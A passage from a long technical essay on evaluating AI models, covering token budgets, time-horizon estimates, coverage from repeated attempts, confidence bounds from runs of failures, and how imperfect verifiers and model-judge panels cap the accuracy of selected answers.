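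The post also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. This is steeper than the fitted relationship, under which a one-hour task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The comparison also covers only tasks that some agent solved. It is more useful for guessing which tasks will need the most tokens than for setting an exact cap.

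A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

The same effect changes estimates of a model's time horizon, which AISI measures at an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. On hacking tasks, raising the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, increased the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The estimate for one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at the larger budget.

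The time-horizon estimates are themselves uncertain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, so they do little to distinguish the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks are very long, and the human times for those are more often guesses.

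*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which also reanalyzed METR's data, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that stretches all human times equally would also leave the ratio between two budgets unchanged, so AISI's sevenfold increase is more trustworthy than its 14-hour figure.

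METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November update, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks leave room for strong models' scores to differ, but they make each point on a budget curve more expensive.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

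An average score can rise through quite different improvements, and McFadyen and colleagues separate three of them. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them.

They used this split to compare older and newer models at large budgets. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the newest model was 63 percentage points more likely than the oldest to reach a FrontierMath task of average difficulty. The difference was 49 points on the hacking tasks, 25 on TerminalBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved by 10 to 61 points on every benchmark except HealthBench.

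Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter of the oldest models' tokens on the hacking tasks and two thirds on TerminalBench. There was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which could make them look wasteful, but the results were similar when the researchers considered only tasks that every model could solve. (Too few FrontierMath problems met that condition for a comparison.)

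Someone testing a weak spot can make the same comparison of reach and reliability between two budgets instead of two models. If reach grows, the extra tokens let the model do tasks it could not do before. If only reliability grows, the model succeeds more often at tasks it could already do, which may be all the user needs. If neither grows, the larger budget has not helped.

Buying a newer model is not a safe substitute for this test. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An organization that depends on one of those tasks would get worse results on it after upgrading, even if every average score went up.

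### One long attempt or ten short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens allows one attempt of up to 10 million tokens or ten attempts of up to 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by cutting off their recorded attempts at different lengths. They scored the ten short attempts by coverage, which counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten become better |
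|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The last column shows how many tokens an attempt needs before it is worth starting another. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts began to outperform one when each had about 22,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, each needed 2 to 3 million, and splitting a smaller budget ten ways would leave all ten attempts unfinished. The requirement is probably higher there because the model has to read and change a large amount of code before it can solve anything.

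Both methods have the same token budget, but they don't necessarily use the same number of tokens. Many long attempts on Humanity's Last Exam stopped early because the model kept giving the same answer. Ten fresh starts could use more of the budget and gave the model ten chances to begin differently. Parallel attempts are therefore a sensible choice when a model gets stuck, but the comparison doesn't show that they are more efficient per token.

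The HealthBench figure is probably too high. For this comparison, an answer counted as correct if it scored above 0.38, and the automatic grader's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24. Such errors don't cancel out when only the best of ten answers counts. McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do because they go in both directions, but that reasoning applies to an average. If the errors were independent, an answer whose true score was 0.30 would pass in about 37% of gradings, and at least one of ten such answers would almost certainly pass. The errors cluster on particular questions, which makes the effect smaller. The grader was far more dependable on Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted only one of 2,186 wrong submissions.

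Newer models gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. For a user with a recent model and a long task, a longer attempt is therefore the better option to try first.

### Credit for any correct submission

In all these results, an attempt counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. This rule is generous because a user without an answer key would not know which submission to take.

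On Humanity's Last Exam, the published averages imply that models got about 24% of the questions right with their first submission. About a third of the questions had a correct answer somewhere among the submissions when there was no feedback, and about half did with perfect feedback. Reaching half requires a way to confirm when an answer is correct, so that the model can stop there. This is realistic for code with good tests but not for a question whose answer nobody knows.

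In a secondary analysis of the attempts without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it, so a user could take the last submission without losing anything. The comparison between serial and parallel spending came out the same under all three scoring rules. A small pilot suggested that a language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions.

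SWE-Bench Pro also shows that retries can help even when the token curve is flat. Repeated submissions raised the success rate by 14.4 points on average, and 90% of that gain came within three or four submissions. Nearly all of the gain came before 16 million tokens, which is why the next 14 million added only 0.3 points. For a user who allows just one submission, permitting three more may be a better use of money than raising the token limit.

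### Whether spending widens the unevenness

Extra computation could raise every score and still make a model more uneven if it helps strong skills more than weak ones. AISI observes that gains appear strongest in areas such as code, cybersecurity and mathematics, where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. Models are already strong in these areas, partly because developers can train them on problems with automatically checkable answers.

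METR's November update supports the claim about existing strengths. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's account, reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

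A larger budget could improve all of a model's scores and still raise J, the standard deviation of those scores relative to people. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 2.0 in a checkable skill and −1.0 in a skill that depends on judgment, so J is 1.5. If a larger budget for both raises the scores to 2.4 and −0.9, J rises to 1.65, and the weak skill that the user wanted to repair improves by only 0.1.

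This argument applies to raising the budget for all work, for instance by choosing a higher reasoning effort. If the user spends more only on the weak skill, the scores become 2.0 and −0.9, and J falls to 1.45. Targeted spending narrows the gap whenever it improves the weak skill, but the gain may be too small to justify the price.

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that a larger budget can help even where a model cannot test its answers. The models gained 8.3 points there without tools or feedback. However, this gain depends on the generous scoring rule, and the exam is a poor example of a weak skill because a model that correctly answers a quarter of its expert-level questions has a low raw score but would be far ahead of most people.

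Scores on strong skills may also have no room left to rise. In the earlier example with the AIME mathematics contest, full marks corresponded to a standardized score of 2.5. For a model already at that limit, J would fall with any improvement in a weaker skill. McFadyen and colleagues saw a related pattern on TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where newer models tended to gain less from repeated submissions because they solved more tasks the first time. But once evaluators replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, as METR did with its longer tasks, a larger budget can raise the strong score again.

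A comparison of two of AISI's benchmarks suggests that external feedback can determine whether repeated submissions widen or narrow the gap between strong and weak scores. The models started much higher on SWE-Bench Pro than on Humanity's Last Exam. Without feedback, repeated submissions added 12.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 9.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, so the gap grew by 3.4 points. With perfect feedback, they added 16.0 and 25.2 points, and the gap shrank by 9.2. Two benchmarks are too few for a general rule, and these are raw scores without a human comparison.

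The widening argument is therefore plausible for uniform increases in budget, but nobody has tested it properly. All seven of AISI's benchmarks are hard for people too, so they can't show how a larger budget affects the failures on easy tasks that make models seem so uneven. A direct test would run the same models at several budgets on questions that nearly everyone answers correctly and on tasks at which the models excel. Testing judgment as well would be more expensive, because people would have to grade the answers at every budget, as METR's staff did for the evaluations that models designed.

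## Telling tasks solved sometimes from tasks never solved

A model that scores 20% on a category of tasks may solve each task in one attempt out of five, or it may solve a fifth of the tasks every time and the rest never. More attempts would help a lot in the first case but waste money in the second. The average score is the same in both cases, so a user has to run each task several times and count its successes to tell which case applies.

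### Coverage and how to estimate it

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 20%, coverage is 67% with five attempts and 89% with ten. If p is zero, it stays at zero.

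AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, made up to a million attempts per problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) later studied repeated attempts systematically in *Large Language Monkeys*, drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem on several kinds of task. On a set of software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, the most they tried on that set. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Eight Pythia models solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 attempts, possibly because they had seen less code in training.

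A tester never knows p exactly, and inserting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased answer. Suppose a model solves a task once in 32 attempts. With p = 1/32, the formula gives a coverage of 27% for ten attempts. The standard estimator instead considers every possible set of ten among the 32 recorded attempts:

estimated coverage = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number of successes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) explains that the fraction is the share of sets of k attempts that contain only failures. In the example the estimate is 31%, because the one success belongs to 10 out of every 32 sets. The simpler calculation is too low on average because coverage rises more slowly as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the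 same amount lowers it.

### Why the average success rate misleads

The same flattening causes a much larger error when a tester averages p across tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with 128 mathematics problems and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model is so old and small that its results are useful here only for the arithmetic. Its average success rate per attempt is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, coverage with ten attempts would be 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%. Calculating coverage for each problem separately and then averaging gives 61%.

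The difference arises mainly because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If those 44 contribute nothing, the other 84 must have an average success rate of about 41%. If the 84 were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve nearly all of them, which is 65% of the full set. The remaining four points of the difference come from the 84 varying in difficulty.

A model can sometimes solve problems it almost always fails if it gets enough attempts. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Brown and colleagues found that this model reached the correct final answer at least once on 126 of the 128 problems, a coverage of 98.44%. These include at least 42 of the 44 hard problems. Attempts were graded by their final answers, so some of these successes may have been lucky guesses. Someone limited to ten attempts would have only about a 1% chance of solving a problem that the model solves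 once in a thousand tries.

Frontier models show the same pattern. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own code over a series of steps. A run succeeds only if it earns full credit at every step. Nine models attempted each of 69 tasks four times. The third column below applies the coverage formula to each model's average success rate.

| Model | Average success rate | Coverage with four runs if all tasks were equally hard | Measured coverage |
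|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 35% | 27.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 54% | 24.6% |

Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in more runs than Gemini 4 Argon but solved fewer tasks. It solved 17 tasks, averaging about three successes in four runs on each, while Gemini 4 Argon solved 19, averaging about one and a half. Retries therefore add much more to Gemini 4 Argon's score. Thirty-eight tasks remained unsolved after 36 runs each, spread across nine models.

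Unsolved tasks also tend to cluster by type. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max made three attempts at each of about 3,000 tasks involving scientific software. The share solved rose from 22.8% after one attempt to 27.9% after three, but in 20 of the 46 task families no task was solved. The small rise is hard to interpret because the three attempts were probably not equivalent. The first solved 685 tasks, while the other two solved only about 370 each, judging by the published counts.

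### Thirty-two attempts by small and large models

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) used repeated attempts to find out why small models do worse than large ones at command-line work. They tested two 9-billion-parameter models that can run on a consumer device: Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for command-line work. They compared these with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and is among the strongest models with downloadable weights, though the best systems on the public leaderboard score far higher. Each model made 32 independent attempts at each of the 100 tasks in TBLite and the 89 harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and each task's own tests graded the results.

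On TBLite, Tmax-9B solved 55.1% of tasks with one attempt and GLM-5.2 solved 72.8%, a gap of 17.7 percentage points. With 32 attempts, they solved 84.0% and 92.0% of tasks at least once, so the gap shrank to 8.0 points. Qwen3.5-9B solved 42.0% with one attempt and 85.0% with 32, one task more than Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B's extra training thus made success more frequent but, as far as this test can show, did not increase the number of tasks the model could solve.

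The gap narrowed partly because GLM-5.2 started closer to the maximum score and had less room to improve. Tmax-9B started with 1.65 times as many failures as GLM-5.2 and ended with twice as many (16 unsolved tasks against 8). The starting gap is also uncertain, because GLM-5.2 averaged 79.7% in a separate three-trial test with the same set-up.

More of the gap remained on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Using 32 attempts raised Tmax-9B from 31.5% to 61.8%, only about level with GLM-5.2's 62.3% on a single attempt. Tmax-9B never solved 34 of the 89 tasks.

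A user must also identify a successful attempt. Suvarna and colleagues gave all three models the same logs of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and submitted the attempt that each model scored highest. On TBLite, choosing at random would have solved 42.0% of tasks, and choosing a successful attempt wherever one existed would have solved 85.0%. The two small models' choices solved 54.2% and 55.4%, and GLM-5.2's solved 64.6%. The small models also chose worse on the harder benchmark, solving 35.8% and 37.2% of tasks, compared with 44.0% for GLM-5.2. The models could only read the logs, so the test doesn't show how well they would choose if they could run checks of their own.

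Suvarna and colleagues also tried a diagnosis that takes less computation, asking each model in advance whether it could do a task, and all three models were overconfident. On TBLite, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the gap was 2 to 3 points larger on the harder benchmark. On one authentication task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

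### When a second model helps

A user whose model keeps failing might give some of the attempts to another model. This helps only if the other model does better on the tasks the first one still fails. Suppose model A always solves 70 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 30. Adding a model that solves 60 tasks, all of them among A's 70, gives no new solutions, while a weaker model that solves 20 tasks adds ten if half of its successes are among the 30.

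Iyengar turns this into an exact condition for a fixed budget of N attempts and a perfect verifier. Let p_A and p_B be the two models' chances of solving a given task, and let w = (1 − p_A)ᴺ be the chance that A fails it N times. Some mixture of the two models, treating the budget as divisible, has higher coverage than A alone exactly when:

average of w × log(1 − p_B) < average of w × log(1 − p_A)

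The averages run over all tasks. The logarithm is zero for a model that can't solve the task and becomes more negative as its chances improve. The weight w is near zero where A is reliable and equals one where A never succeeds, so the answer depends on B's results on the tasks A persistently fails and hardly at all on B's overall score.

Models often fail on the same tasks. In Iyengar's mathematics data, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems were correlated at 0.80, and both models solved the same 38 of 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures had been independent. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for software agents, 26 of the 500 issues were not solved by any of the 175 submitted systems.

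Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee different failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer the questions in ten benchmarks five times each. Pairs of models gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. To find pairs that fail more independently, the researchers measured how well a file-compression program could jointly compress two models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth. Differences in the meaning of the answers alone did not predict this agreement, with values of 0.141 and 0.139. The compression measure is a modest predictor, and a user who already has a list of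 failed tasks can try the second model on them instead.

Visual tasks may offer more room for mixing models. On the rope-tracing and region-counting tests, Zhang and colleagues found a weak overlap between the successes of six frontier models, and no image that all six got right. But the best model solved 9 of 85 images, and with so few successes the overlap would be small even if the models shared most of their weaknesses.

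### Why success stays near zero

The first thing to check is the task itself. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct could not reach full coverage on a set of school mathematics problems because the answer key contained an error. Neither more attempts nor a better model can overcome such an error.

Missing knowledge is almost as hard to overcome, since a model can only guess at a fact it never learned. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually produced it when given the passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model usually got each of four questions about it right, including two that asked for the connection in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could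 not recall 25% to 33% of the facts without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. However, developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia. A model would not have learned most of a company's private records and would need access to the documents.

When a model has trouble recalling a fact, turning on reasoning can help more than drawing more answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) drew up to 100 answers per factual question from three models, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the models answered a larger share of questions correctly at least once, and the gap often grew as more answers were drawn. For Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, reasoning nearly doubled that share at some numbers of answers. The models had therefore learned some facts that they effectively could not recall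 without reasoning, even over repeated attempts.

Retries also tend not to fix failures caused by misreading an image. GPT-5.5 got none of the five images right in 11 of Zhang and colleagues' 17 task types. A new attempt can succeed if the model misreads the image differently each time, but a model that repeats the same misreading, as all three did with the flag in Elorian's example, needs a closer view or a tool for measuring the image.

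A missing or unsuitable tool keeps p at zero until someone changes the set-up. How the model has to use the terminal also matters, even when every set-up provides one. Suvarna and colleagues ran three models in four set-ups on TBLite, and Qwen3.5-9B's average score ranged from 25.0% to 43.1%. The set-up in which GLM-5.2 did best, at 84.2%, was the worst for Tmax-9B, at 47.1%. That set-up requires the model to send keystrokes to a live terminal and write its commands in a complex format, which probably explains why the small Tmax-9B struggled. These scores are averages, so they don't show how many tasks had p rise from zero.

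More attempts are most promising when the model can use a method that works but usually tries one that doesn't. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) models each attempt as a choice among approaches with different chances of success, and derives the chance of solving a task when the model changes its approach after a failure. In an invented example, a model uses an approach that never works 98% of the time and one that works in half of its attempts the other 2%. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of success, so ten attempts give about 10% coverage. If the model switches between the two approaches after every failure, it uses the working one in five of the ten attempts, and coverage rises to 97%. Switching requires a verifier that detects the failure and an alternative that the model can find or a person can suggest.

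Training can make such a wrong choice more persistent. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared small models before and after training that rewards correct answers. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its predecessor never solved in thousands of attempts, but it no longer solved 175 that the predecessor had. On a puzzle about counting legs, the first version of ProRL solved 28% of questions with one attempt, while the model it was trained from solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, ProRL solved 30% and the original model solved 40%. Training had improved the single-attempt score but reduced the gain from retrying. The main comparisons used models of at most 14 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

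### Tracing a failure in a controlled experiment

Some of these causes are easier to trace in the small networks of *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, which have about 40,000 parameters and learn an invented game. In each round, the network sees four weights placed in five slots. A low total weight in slot 1 switches a hidden mode off, a high total switches it on, and a middle total leaves it unchanged. The mode sets the odds for the next round, which the network has to predict. It therefore needs both the total in slot 1 and a memory of earlier rounds.

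The networks' average error was tiny, but they misread particular boards. In one test of three networks, 433 of 473 misreadings occurred when the total in slot 1 was within one unit of a cutoff between categories, although less than 4% of all possible boards have such a total. Retries would not have helped, because these networks always make the same prediction for the same sequence of boards.

Further experiments tested learning the totals separately from using them. Networks that learned to output the totals but could not use that output in their prediction misread 331, 725 and 637 boards in three runs. Connecting the output to the prediction reduced the misreadings to 117, 43 and 39. When given exact totals, the networks misread at most two boards if each possible total had its own input, but 10 to 317 if the total was entered as a number. A network that computed the totals perfectly could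 also lose this ability after one training step that targeted only the prediction.

This resembles the difference between not knowing a fact and failing to recall it, because a network can hold the right information without using it in its answer. But the experiment covered one artificial game with three runs per condition, and some failures remained even when the networks received exact totals.

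### How many failures rule out a small chance

A run of failures can never prove that p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is exactly zero. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. A tester can, however, calculate how large p could still be. If n attempts all fail, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. The table shows this limit for several values of n, along with the chance that a task with p = 0.02 would produce no successes.

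| Attempts, all failed | Highest p still plausible | Chance of this result if p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 8 | 31% | 85% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 52% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 4.9% |

Ruling out a 2% success rate takes 149 consecutive failures at 95% confidence and 228 at 99%. Even the 32 attempts in *Blind Spots* would all fail about half the time on a task with that success rate. *AOI* (2026), a study of automated fault diagnosis in cloud systems, describes 29 tasks that failed in all five rounds as "hard capability boundaries". Five failures are far too few to show that, because a model with a 20% chance of solving a task would fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

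*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) shows how tasks that an agent has never solved can turn out to be solvable. A small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions later solved seven of the 83, succeeding in 10 of 664 runs. The modifications may have helped, but chance could also explain these successes, because an agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing it in all eight runs.

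Testing a whole category takes fewer attempts per task. If 30 similar tasks get five attempts each and all 150 fail, their average chance of success per attempt is probably below 2%, although one or two tasks could be well above that. A rare success also needs checking, because the verifier may have accepted a wrong answer. If a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of failures, a task the model never solves would appear to be solved about three times in 149 attempts.

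The number of attempts worth making depends on what the user would do with the answer. Someone willing to pay for at most ten attempts per task would solve a task with p = 0.02 only 18% of the time, so they have little reason to make 149 attempts to check whether p is zero.

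## Choosing among answers with an imperfect check

A user has to submit one answer, so high coverage is not enough. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% coverage on the 128 mathematics problems discussed earlier. In Iyengar's analysis, however, submitting the model's most common answer to each problem keeps the success rate near 43%, no matter how many attempts are counted in the vote. If the answer a model is most likely to give is wrong, more attempts only make that answer more certain to win the vote.

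### Kinds of verifier

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs, so a faulty program passes if it fails only on other inputs. A majority vote takes little computation, but it measures only agreement. A model judge can assess answers to almost any kind of task, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. A trained scorer, also called a reward model, gives each answer a number, and the system can either accept every answer above a threshold or submit the one with the highest score. A proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof and almost never accepts an invalid one, but someone has to state the claim in the checker's language first.

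People can judge things that no program can, such as whether an answer is useful, but their time is expensive. In First Proof, a mathematics competition for AI systems, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*).

Checking helps most when it is easier than answering, as it often is for code and mathematics but may not be for facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a test in which Qwen-2, an older model, was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them. A judge model that can't supply the date a treaty was signed has little basis for rejecting a plausible wrong one.

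### The precision ceiling

Iyengar derives an exact formula for a procedure that makes N attempts, discards the answers the verifier rejects, and submits one of the rest at random. If the verifier rejects every answer, the task counts as a failure. Let p be the model's chance of solving the task on one attempt. Let t be the true acceptance rate, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and let f be its false acceptance rate.

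One attempt yields a correct, accepted answer with probability a = tp, and a wrong, accepted answer with probability f(1 − p). The chance that the verifier accepts the answer at all is therefore:

s = a + f(1 − p)

Of the accepted answers, a share a/s is correct. The chance that N attempts produce at least one accepted answer is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, by the same reasoning as for coverage. If the attempts are independent, the number of accepted answers has no bearing on whether the chosen one is correct, so the two probabilities can be multiplied:

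success = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

As N grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, so the success rate approaches a/s. This limit is the precision ceiling, the highest success rate that more attempts can reach with this verifier. The formula also holds if you stop at the first accepted answer, because that answer is no more likely to be correct than any other accepted answer.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model solves a task 20% of the time, the probability that an answer is correct and accepted, a, is 0.18, and the probability that it is wrong and accepted is 0.08. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore 0.18/0.26, or 69%. If the model solves a task only 2% of the time, those probabilities are 0.018 and 0.098, and the ceiling falls to 0.018/0.116, or 15.5%.

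| Attempts | Coverage at p = 20% | Success at p = 20% | Coverage at p = 2% | Success at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 69% | 87% | 15.5% |

With 100 attempts at the harder task, there is an 87% chance that a correct answer is among the candidates, yet the submitted answer is wrong more than five times out of six. On both tasks, the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 9 here. That turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4 on the easier task, but odds of 1 to 49 into only 9 to 49 on the harder one. The verifier therefore helps a model least where the model is weakest, which is where a user most wants to repair it. To raise the ceiling to 90%, the false acceptance rate would have to be at most 2.5% on the easier task and about 0.2% on the harder one.

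False rejections do less damage when there are many attempts. If f is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any t above zero, and a low t only means more attempts are needed. But with a single attempt, no later attempt can make up for a false rejection. In Iyengar's data on a software agent, submitting the only attempt unchecked solved 32.5% of issues, while submitting it only if a model judge scored it at least 0.5 solved 25.1%.

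A small false acceptance rate is also harmless at first. Iyengar shows that false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most N × f, so with f at 0.1% and ten attempts they cost no more than one percentage point. (All of this applies to one task at a time. For a whole category, the result has to be averaged over tasks of unequal difficulty.)

### What happens on hard tasks in practice

A Google DeepMind project shows how low a verifier's precision can be when a model rarely succeeds. In December 2025, the team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia's own model verifier accepted 212 answers. People could clearly grade 200 of them, and 137 of those were fundamentally flawed. The verifier was still useful, because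 the team could not have read answers to all 700 problems, but its acceptance was far from enough to trust an answer.

The formula also implies that an answer deserves less trust if the verifier accepted it only after many rejections, which suggest that p is low. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer, and experts then regraded a sample of the accepted ones. The experts judged 28% of the accepted answers wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight.

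Two model judges that regraded the same answers found less than half as many errors, so a user who audits a verifier with another model may greatly underestimate the problem. Rao and colleagues studied models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the exact percentages will differ for frontier models. But the direction of the effect follows from the arithmetic whenever the verifier accepts some wrong answers and tasks vary in difficulty.

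### Submitting the highest score

A system with a trained scorer can submit its highest-scoring answer instead of choosing at random among the accepted ones. With many attempts, success then depends on the share of the very highest-scoring answers that are correct, which can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers.

Iyengar tested Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many weaker verifiers, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and found that it did better than model judges on one benchmark and worse on another. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, submitting the answer with the highest Weaver score succeeded on 86% to 93% of problems, depending on the number of attempts, compared with about 81% when model judges selected the answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver reached about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% from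 a single call to a judge. A scorer that works well in one category may be a poor choice in another, so a user has to measure it in the category that needs repair.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Asking several judges and taking a majority vote reduces false acceptances if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six judges, so a majority vote would accept them too.

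More judges can even lower precision. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a single judge accepts, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the shares that a majority of k judges accepts. The precision ceiling falls exactly when:

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

Having a panel of judges vote lowers the ceiling, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct, if the vote raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. Suppose that 60% of wrong answers look right to three quarters of judges, while the other 40% look right to only one judge in twenty. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, but a very large panel deciding by majority accepts the whole first group, or 60%. Suppose also that 90% of correct answers convince every judge and the rest convince none, so a single judge and the panel both accept 90% of correct answers. For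 a model with a 40% solve rate, replacing one judge with the panel lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

The real judges barely met the condition on MATH-500. Going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% (a factor of 1.05) and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% (a factor of 1.03). The measured success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the extra calls wasted money but did little harm. On GPQA, the extra calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 1.2 points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

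Newer judges are more accurate, but they share more of their remaining mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. They summarize a panel of n judges by its effective size:

effective size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

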